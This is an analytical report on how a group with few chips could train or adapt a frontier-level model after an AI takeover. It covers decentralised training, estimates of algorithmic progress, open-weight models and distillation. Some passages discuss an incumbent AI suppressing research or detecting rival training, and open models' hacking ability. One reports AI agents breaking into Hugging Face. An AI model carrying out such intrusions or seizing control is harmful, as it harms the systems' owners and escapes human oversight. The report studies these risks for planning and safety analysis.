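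If the copies drift apart between exchanges, the model could end up worse. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) found that DiLoCo's results improve predictably as models grow and, with well-chosen settings, improve faster than those of ordinary data parallelism. This is encouraging for the project, since its model would be much larger than any in these experiments.

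DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Each site sends pieces of its model to a central coordinator, which combines whatever has arrived without waiting for slow or broken sites. With eight separate groups of chips, the results were about as good as those of ordinary training at every size tested, up to 9 billion parameters for conventional models and 3.8 billion active parameters for mixture-of-experts models.

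They also simulated breakdowns, assuming that each chip fails once a year. With 1.2 million chips, the decoupled system spent 88% of its time on useful training, against 58% for ordinary training that can continue without broken parts. With 150,000 chips, the figures were 98% and 88%. The project would have far fewer than 150,000 chips, so it would gain little from this resistance to failure and much more from the ability to work with separate sites.

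Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro across several sites would require fast connections between them. DeepSeek processed up to 94.4 million tokens per step, which implies about 340,000 steps, or one every 23 seconds in a 90-day run. Sending a 16-bit correction for every parameter at every step would take more than a terabit per second from each site, and sending it only every 30 steps would still take about 37 gigabits per second.

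Compression can reduce the required bandwidth much further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends only the largest 1 in 64 values and stores each in 14 bits. Each site adds what it leaves out to later messages, so most of the information arrives eventually. With this method, each of eight sites would have to send about half a gigabit per second and receive about 3.6, which an ordinary commercial fibre connection could handle. However, no published run has tried the method on a model of this size, where the rounding and omissions might do more harm.

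Memory limits how many sites the project could split its chips across. With DiLoCo, each site needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model, which for DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes the same 320 or so H100s as before. The 3,100 chips of the 90-day run could therefore fill eight or nine sites, and the 750 chips of the year-long run could fill only two. A thousand supporters with a few chips each could not use this method.

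### Training over the public internet

Some groups have trained models on scattered hardware, mostly to make AI development less dependent on large companies. The largest model fully trained this way appears to be Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters. Lidin and colleagues let anyone with at least eight B200s join, and used up to 20 participants at a time. After every 20 minutes of training, participants spent 70 seconds exchanging results, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model of similar size.

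This is a small penalty, but each participant was in effect a small data centre. Cruz criticises the approach in *Orion-100B* because a participant's hardware cost about $50 an hour to rent, so hardly anyone could take part. His company, Macrocosmos, instead divides the model between participants. Each chip holds a few layers and passes its results on to the next, and the software compresses those results 64-fold. Using 48 A100s in five American data centres, this system trained a model of 100 billion parameters at about 65% of the speed the same chips would have reached in one place. Pauses to synchronise the copies took up another 18% of the total time. Macrocosmos stopped after about two days to save money, so the run provides some evidence about speed but almost none about how good the finished model would have been.

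Avraham and colleagues, at the company Pluralis, went furthest towards using hardware that people have at home. They also divided the model between participants and restricted outside contributors to consumer and workstation-class chips. The run lasted 40 days, with about 60 contributors connected at a time and 330 machines over the whole period, plus some that Pluralis rented or owned. For each unit of rated computing power, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s would have. Its error stayed slightly above that of a comparison run in a single cluster.

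| Run | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware in use at once | Efficiency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | up to 112 H100s | 82% of time spent computing | Lidin and colleagues |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | up to about 160 B200s | 94.5% of time spent computing | Lidin and colleagues |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | about 100 machines, many with consumer chips | 63% of a central cluster | Avraham and colleagues |
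| Orion-100B (stopped early) | 100 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s | 65% of a central cluster, before pauses | Cruz |

The efficiency figures don't all measure the same thing. A chip can spend 94.5% of its time computing and still have low utilisation during that time. These training runs also all used far less compute than the project would need. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute in the DeepSeek-V4-Pro baseline, and Pluralis-8B about a three-hundredth.

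There are claims of larger runs. 0G, which promotes a rival system called DiLoCoX, gives its size as 107 billion parameters, but describes it as a general training framework, unlike Covenant-72B, a model that people can download. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the network behind Covenant-72B was planning a trillion-parameter run. The resulting model would be close to DeepSeek-V4-Pro in total size, though the compute needed would also depend on how many parameters were active and how much text it was trained on.

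Public supercomputers may be a more realistic alternative to company data centres. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, discusses pre-training a mixture-of-experts model of about a trillion parameters on shared European machines, which people had previously thought unworkable, partly because of the links between chips.

### Older and consumer chips

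If the project had to use older chips, it would need more of them and more electricity. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's speed, so a 90-day run would take about 9,700 A100s instead of 3,100 H100s. Each A100 draws less power than an H100, but together they would need roughly 8 megawatts, nearly twice as much as the H100s. H20s are slower still, so the run would take about 20,000 of them.

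Mixing different types of chip causes a further loss. When every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next, they all run at the speed of the slowest. Douillard and colleagues tested their system on two types of Google chip, where the slowest groups were 18% behind the fastest, and then added another 10% of random variation. Waiting for every group cut useful time to 84%. Never waiting kept all the chips busy but made the model noticeably worse, particularly at understanding images. When the coordinator waited briefly for late results, the chips stayed busy and the model was about as good as when it waited for every group. The experiment used a small model, with 2 billion parameters.

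The same system can also use chips that are available only some of the time. In one test, doubling the number of chips for part of a run cut training time by 25% with no loss of quality. This could help a project whose supporters can lend it a data centre only at night.

Consumer chips are the hardest to use. At the efficiency Pluralis achieved, the 90-day baseline would need consumer hardware with a combined rated speed equal to about 4,900 H100s. The contributors' machines averaged a little over a third of an H100's rated speed, so the run would need around 13,000 of them running constantly. Pluralis required each machine to have at least 24 gigabytes of memory on the graphics card, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. Many gaming computers don't meet these requirements.

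The real number would probably be higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has nearly 190 times as many parameters as Pluralis-8B, so the software would have to cut it into far more pieces, and each token would pass through all of them in turn. Every extra hop over the internet adds delay and another chance of failure. When too many machines at one stage of the Pluralis run dropped out, the whole system slowed down because the other stages had to wait.

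Letting in thousands of strangers would also give the incumbent an easy way to interfere. Macrocosmos's first public run, for a model of 15 billion parameters, opened in June 2025 and collapsed almost immediately. Cruz blames both overload and attacks by participants. Later systems have better defences. Covenant-72B's software runs quick checks on every participant and tests a sample of the contributions to see whether they improve the model. Pluralis checks that newcomers are running unmodified software. These defences are meant to stop people who want to cheat or cause trouble, and they might not stop an incumbent much more capable than the people who wrote them.

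Even if the incumbent took no part in the training run, it could probably detect it. Barnett suggests that a government trying to prevent illegal training could ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but admits that a competent group might disguise them. An incumbent with access to the same networks could look for the same patterns. A run across eight trusted sites with private connections would be easier to conceal than one across 13,000 homes.

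Scattered chips are better suited to reinforcement learning than to pre-training, because much of reinforcement learning consists of attempting practice problems, which different machines can do almost independently. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a very large future run to go to such practice and to generating training data, both of which are easier to spread out. Running a model also takes much less memory than training it. The finished version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro stores most of its weights in only 4 bits each, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), so two servers with eight H100s each could hold a copy. The project could therefore save its best-connected sites for pre-training and run the practice problems on smaller groups of chips elsewhere.

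## How far better algorithms and data lower the requirement

The baseline of 1,500 H100s for 180 days reflects the methods DeepSeek was using in early 2026. With another year of progress in algorithms and data, a project could probably reach the same ability with fewer chips, but how many fewer is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an improvement of 2 to 6 times a year, while the estimates Barnett collects go up to 60. They differ partly because the data is poor and partly because people are measuring different things.

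### Catching up and moving ahead

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match an ability that some model already has. If one developer reaches a certain score with 10²⁵ FLOP and another reaches the same score a year later with 10²⁴, catch-up progress that year was tenfold.

Frontier progress is how much the best models improve each year because of better algorithms and data, rather than more compute. It is harder to measure because nobody trains a huge model with last year's methods for comparison. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on this scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The paper estimates that they would have gained about 0.3 points a year if training compute had stayed the same.

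Catching up is often easier than leading because a follower knows the goal is reachable, can sometimes read how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. But progress at the frontier isn't necessarily slower in every respect. If extra compute has diminishing returns there, a better algorithm may improve capability as much as a very large increase in compute would.

The project would need only catch-up progress to match DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it would need frontier progress to build something better than any model people can obtain. Using a catch-up rate to estimate the compute for that second goal would give a figure that is much too low.

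### Following the cheapest models

The most direct way to measure catch-up is to pick a level of ability, find each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fit a line to those models' training compute over time. Aaron Scher, the first author of the proposed international agreement on superintelligence, did this in December 2025 for models from 2023 to 2025. Scher measured ability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted a separate line for every five points on the index.

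The lines gave very different rates. The compute requirement appeared to fall by a factor of 30,000 a year at 45 points and by a factor of 2 at 50 points. The median was 16. An average that weighted the levels by Scher's judgement was 57, usually rounded to 60. Epoch AI lists Scher's overall view as 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gives a similar result. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a rate of reduction equal to about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model cost more to run because it writes out long reasoning before it answers.

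Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the benchmark study with Ho and colleagues, objected that Scher's result depended heavily on two wasteful models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 were widely believed to have used far more compute than they needed, so later models would look very efficient by comparison. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. Shah accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought this was still a large change from removing one or two models.

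Shah's other objections are stronger. A method that gives 30,000 at one level of ability and 2 at the next is very sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter. Newer models may also do well partly because their developers trained them for the benchmarks, or because the questions had leaked into the training data. And reasoning at length moves some of the compute from training to inference, so training compute no longer measures all the compute an ability requires.

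Scher acknowledged the problems with benchmarks but was less worried about inference, because a single task usually costs little. In one study, an AI-written cyberattack cost about $24. That is a reasonable answer if the concern is criminals, but it is less reassuring for the project, which might have to run a great many copies of its AI against an opponent doing the same.

Scher's and Shah's predictions were closer than the argument suggests. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would match it with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold reduction, but warned that the index would exaggerate the true progress.

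That date has passed, and nobody appears to have published a test of the prediction. A fair test needs a model with a known training compute and a score on a comparable version of the index, and Scher expected the index to change. The prediction was bold, because 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP is only about 30 H100s running for 180 days at 40% utilisation. The Marin team planned to use 14 times as much for the run it started a month before the deadline, but this is weak evidence against the prediction, since a team with better methods may aim for a more capable model. Even a clear result would have done little to show who was right, because each forecast lay well within the other's 80% interval.

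### Fitting a formula to many models

The other approach uses a statistical model of how ability depends on compute and time. Ho and colleagues used this formula:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from adding compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The estimate of k comes from families of models that Meta trained in the same way at different sizes. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

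That result depends heavily on k, which comes from only three families of four models each. The first two Llama families give values of 5 and 4 times a year for k, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The team could not explain the difference. The formula also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one.

The best-known estimate, from a 2024 study that Anson Ho also led, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, for models from 2012 to 2023, so it is more useful as a record of past progress than as a forecast. It leaves out most of what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning and reasoning.

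Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a more practical measure of ability: the evaluation group METR's estimate of the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They estimated how much of the growth in that length came from compute and attributed the rest to better methods. Their estimate for better methods, including post-training, was 3.5 times a year.

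| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho's 2024 study | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks, including some post-training | 3.5 times | 2 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks, mostly pre-training | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Aaron Scher | Cheapest models, 2023–2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
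| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The last row is a judgement based on the others. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, acknowledges that the evidence is weak. The formulas usually assume, falsely, that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and correcting this could greatly lower some estimates of the rate of progress. There is also too little public data on post-training compute to measure progress there properly. But the results from the different methods are all consistent with rapid progress, as are simple comparisons. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a 2- to 5-fold improvement each year.

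A tenfold yearly drop in the compute needed to catch up seems a sensible middle estimate under normal conditions. Threefold is probably too low now that post-training matters so much, a point on which even Shah agreed with Scher. Twentyfold is possible, but that estimate relies on a method that counts a reduction in training compute as a saving even when the model needs more compute to run.

### Gains that depend on the size of the run

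A tenfold efficiency gain every year is hard to reconcile with what developers have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, but they came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods should be nearly a million times as efficient.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular improvements to find out where the gains came from. Most improvements did little. Together, the ones they tested cut the compute needed in these small runs by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

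They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much at around 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. (An earlier version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26.) The switch to Transformers was therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning its benefit grows with the size of the training run.

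This could look like steady invention. If developers adopt the Transformer once and then only build bigger models, their methods will seem to improve every year compared with an LSTM, although they have discovered nothing new. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't rise when measured against ordinary Transformers.

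When the researchers extended their results to the larger training runs of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352, correcting how developers divide compute between model size and amount of text contributed 3.7, and improvements that do not depend on scale contributed 2.6. Together, these gains multiplied efficiency by about 2.1 a year, compared with 2.8 in the 2024 study.

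The 2023 figure is extrapolated more than five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, where the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest models had about 29 million parameters. Few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might shrink the gap. When the team varied the crucial slope by 25% in each direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. That makes the general conclusion more credible than the factor of 352.

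The project already has the Transformer, so any further gains must come from new improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument as progress of about 1.5 times a year for small pre-training runs and 2.5 times for the largest. The project would be nearer the large end, since its baseline run is about 700 times the size of the 2023 runs in the extrapolation.

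But the rival would move towards the small end every time it cut its compute. If a new improvement depended on scale as strongly as the Transformer did in the experiments, a run with a tenth of the compute would get less than half the benefit. Dividing the baseline by 20 therefore assumes that the new methods work just as well in a run one-twentieth of the size.

### Better data as the explanation

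Much of the progress might come from data instead. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), although he sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. Developers trained early language models on lightly filtered web pages. They now filter text heavily, use AI to write training material, and pay experts to produce more. They spend billions of dollars on this, which suggests that better data matters.

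In *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of published model-building recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they cut it by a factor of 1.57 per year.

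A rough calculation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A program called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of tests after about $73 of training, whereas GPT-2 cost around $43,000 to train in 2019. The essay attributes a factor of 6 in this 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to using the chips more efficiently. The project should exclude the last factor because its baseline already assumes that the chips run at 40% of their rated speed. Better data and learning algorithms together cut the training cost by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

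Both figures are far below 10, but both come from small models, and neither includes gains from reinforcement learning. Better data may also help less in large runs. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, while a large one can learn from almost anything. Most of the collections they tested were also selected from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock of text.

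Still, data explains some improvements that scale cannot. Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year before its analysis even though training compute grew little. Both explanations are probably partly right. A larger role for data would help the project, because a good collection of text can improve a modest training run and is easy to copy and store.

### What the rates do to the number of chips

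Applied to the 180-day baseline, the rates give the following:

| Improvement per year | H100s after one year | H100s after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 3 times | 500 | 170 |
| 10 times | 150 | 15 |
| 20 times | 75 | 4 |

These chip counts are only for matching DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training. Some of the reduction in chips needed may already have happened. If methods had improved tenfold a year since DeepSeek released the model in April 2026, the project would have needed fewer than 400 chips by early December.

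The second year is much less believable than the first. Fifteen H100s running for 180 days could perform about 9 × 10²² operations, a fifth of the compute used to train Covenant-72B, which scored close to a 2023 model. Somebody may eventually reach DeepSeek-V4-Pro's level with that little compute, but two years of past progress are not enough reason to plan on it. Barnett warns that limits on compute could stop working altogether if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. That would probably take an entirely new kind of algorithm.

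A smaller cluster would also have to train a smaller model. Seventy-five H100s have 6 terabytes of memory combined, enough to train at most about 375 billion parameters, less than a quarter of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total, so the project could not repeat DeepSeek's run with fewer chips. The smaller size need not be an obstacle, since much of the catch-up so far has come from small models that match the performance of larger ones.

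### If the incumbent stopped open research

These rates come from a period when researchers published freely and had more chips every year. An incumbent could end both. It could shut down the websites where researchers share papers and code, threaten the people who write them, or fill the literature with plausible mistakes. It would have more trouble erasing what people had already downloaded, so the project could keep the methods known at the time of the takeover if somebody had stored them.

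Much of the best knowledge has never been public. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that progress shared across the industry reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 over the period it covers, while differences between developers were as large as 61-fold. The 61-fold figure is an extreme, and models from the same developer also vary a good deal. Still, it suggests that a few engineers from a leading company could help the project more than another year of published papers.

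New discoveries would be harder to make because they require experiments. Whitfill and colleagues model this with an equation from economics:

speed of progress ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of current methods, and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ determines how much additional experiments speed up progress, and β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Over time, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. One cited estimate for OpenAI puts this ratio at about 0.95, so a given percentage increase in experiment compute produces nearly the same percentage increase in efficiency.

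If experiment compute stopped growing, progress would slow down but not stop at once. Suppose methods had been improving tenfold a year, and doubling the experiments makes progress 1.4 to 2 times as fast. With experiment compute frozen at its level on the day of the takeover, methods would improve about 3 to 5 times in the first year. After two years, the total improvement would be about 5 to 10 times, instead of 100.

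The project would be in a far worse position, because even 7,000 H100s would be less than 1% of the compute OpenAI was using for research and development at the end of 2025. Under the same assumptions but with 1% of the earlier experiment compute, the project's own discoveries would reduce its requirement by only 2% to 21% in a year. This model assumes that only chips limit research. Another version gives researchers about two-thirds of the weight, so a large, skilled team could do better, but the project would probably be short of people too.

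Small experiments can also mislead, because an algorithm that works very well in a large run may look ordinary in a small one, or even worse than the method it should replace. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a shortage of compute makes such improvements harder to discover as well as harder to use. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses an earlier version of their results, pre-training efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did. If runs had been fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the Transformer.

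Forethought also cautions that if each increase in compute opens up new possible algorithms, the past is a poor guide to how many remain undiscovered at today's scale. There may be many that researchers never looked for because buying more chips was easier. The project would then have a better chance than the equation implies, particularly if it focused on improvements that work in small runs.

The project might also use existing AI models as researchers. Whether AI research can keep speeding up without more chips is an open question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that it did in 49% of simulations, and that the rate of efficiency progress was by far the largest source of uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation from Anthropic engineers' own reports and concluded that AI's contribution was not yet large enough to sustain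 such a speed-up, though it seemed to be growing. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which the project would lack. The incumbent would have plenty of chips for both experiments and AI researchers, so any speed-up would probably help it more.

A project cut off from outside research should therefore expect to need about as many chips as the best methods required on the day of the takeover, and it would have good reason to start training as soon as it had them.

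## What existing open models and distillation supply

DeepSeek has already done the pre-training run that would take the project 3,100 H100s for 90 days, and anyone can download the resulting weights. If the project started from those weights, it would only need to do further training. It could also test the model before committing its chips, which would remove some of the risk.

The incumbent could not easily take this starting point away. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, notes that once a developer releases weights, people can copy them, share them and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. AISI considers this dangerous because it makes misuse impossible to reverse. The same lack of control would help the project, provided somebody had kept a copy of the weights from before the takeover.

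### The best open models of late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, as the strongest open model in early December. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls it the largest open model in the world. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot released K3 in July with a technical report and key software from its training, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Xinhua, 2026), so the project would get some of the training tools as well as the model. The strongest American open model, Amazon Ergo, came out on 1 December and is smaller, with 1.1 trillion parameters.

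Developers have commercial reasons for giving these models away. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it had too few chips to serve them. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that releasing the weights would let K3 spread on other companies' hardware. A takeover could remove such reasons, so the project should count only on models that were already public.

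These models are so large that they are hard to train on few chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, training every weight in Kimi K3 would take about 45 terabytes of memory, or 560 H100s, however short the run. A technique called LoRA avoids most of this memory use by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them. Stored at four bits each, K3's frozen weights would fit on 18 H100s, with several more needed for working memory. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found that LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning but fell behind when the training data was large compared with the added matrices. Its experiments used much smaller models than K3.

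### How far open models trail

Several groups have measured the lag between open and closed models. Raschka takes an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests, and finds the date a closed model first matched it. Epoch AI uses the ECI in a similar way, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates Kimi K3's ECI from early results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of task a model can complete. The WeirdML benchmark team's *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't download. AISI tests hacking ability, which the "Cyber ECI" in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also measures.

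| Measure | When | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, average | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points | Epoch AI |
| ECI, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
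| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking (Cyber ECI), GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The private benchmarks are probably the best guide for the project because they are less exposed to benchmark training and leaked questions, which can inflate public scores but would not help against an incumbent. The WeirdML team suspects that the lag in real work is even larger. But 8 to 10 months may be too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of the private benchmarks. Planning on a lag of about eight months seems more sensible than planning on three.

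The gap also looks larger in index points than in months. The best ECI score has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points should represent about seven months of progress, not four. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

These figures all measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones. The project would also want to know how long open models will take to reach today's closed frontier. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April release, or nearly 9 months if Moonshot kept to its own trend. Moonshot seems to have been faster. On Raschka's index, its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same ability as Mythos Preview, less than seven months after Mythos Preview came out. This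 is only a rough check, because scaling01 used a different index.

Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. An incumbent would presumably be developed from such a model and keep improving, so the project would face a larger gap than any in the table.

### What open models can already do in a conflict

For a project that aims at denial, hacking ability may matter more than general ability. AISI tests models on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The simulation had no active defenders, which makes it much easier than attacking an alert incumbent. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, turned published Firefox security fixes into working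 attacks on unpatched versions for roughly $1,000 each.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model less capable than the agents, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That is encouraging, but Hugging Face also had its own staff and control of its own systems, and the agents weren't trying to destroy the company.

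### How a student learns from a teacher

The project could reuse somebody else's training by downloading a model's weights or through distillation. It could also combine the two by using a stronger model's outputs to improve the model it had downloaded.

In the original form of distillation, a student model and a teacher model read the same text. At each point, the teacher assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 2%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Ordinary training only uses the token that actually comes next:

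ordinary loss = −log q(actual next token)

Here q is the probability the student gave. The loss is a measure of error, which the training algorithm tries to reduce. Distillation replaces the single right answer with all the teacher's probabilities, p:

distillation loss = −[p(token 1) × log q(token 1) + p(token 2) × log q(token 2) + …]

This loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student therefore also learns that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne, and that both are much more plausible than "banana". Researchers disagree about why training on the teacher's probabilities helps, but a common explanation is that they give the student this extra information.

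The method needs the teacher's full probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide. Their customers can still collect the teacher's text answers, ideally with its written reasoning, and train the student on them with the ordinary loss. This is what most people now mean when they accuse a company of distilling a rival's model.

A student trained only on the teacher's text never learns to recover from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. Training then makes the student less likely to choose tokens the teacher rates as improbable. This gives the student a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning may only provide feedback on whether the final answer was right. The method works best when the project holds the teacher's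 weights, because the teacher has to evaluate text it did not write.

### When distilling beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested when the original method saves compute. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured how well each predicted ordinary web text. For models trained without a teacher, they used this formula:

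loss = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains no matter how large the model or dataset is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. Busbridge and colleagues then fitted a second formula, for student models, that also includes the teacher's loss.

Distillation turned out to be more efficient than ordinary training under two conditions. The student's training compute has to stay below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and the teacher has to exist already or have other uses. Training a teacher just to produce one student takes more compute than training the student directly. With enough compute or data, ordinary training always does at least as well as distillation.

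The project would meet the second condition because it could download a teacher. It would probably meet the first too, since a group short of chips is likely to stop training early. But training the largest students in the main experiments took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly three thousand times less than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training, so the threshold for a large model is uncertain.

Busbridge and colleagues found that as a teacher model gets better at predicting text, its student first improves, then stops improving, and eventually gets worse. They also found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through how well the teacher predicts text. The student gets worse because of a "capacity gap", where the teacher can learn so much better than the student that the student can't imitate it closely enough to benefit. Size is only one part of that difference. A project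 with a small student might therefore get more from a moderately good teacher than from the incumbent.

### What further training has cost

Some published training runs show how much compute it takes to add abilities to an existing model. Most of them train a model to reason at length and then test it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on just 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning from the same starting point. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek turned its V3 base model into a reasoning model, mostly by reinforcement learning. In *Llama-Nemotron*, Bercovich, Levy and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia also turned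 a model based on Meta's Llama into a reasoning model and tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training | Chip-hours | Chips for 90 days | Test score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1: imitating 1,000 solutions | 7 | less than 1 | 27% → 57% (AIME) |
| Qwen3-8B: on-policy distillation | 1,800 | about 1 | 55% → 74% (AIME) |
| Qwen3-8B: reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 8 | 55% → 68% (AIME) |
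| Llama-Nemotron Ultra: reinforcement learning | 140,000 | 65 | 66% → 76% (GPQA) |
| DeepSeek-R1: mostly reinforcement learning | 147,000 | 68 | 16% → 80% (AIME) |

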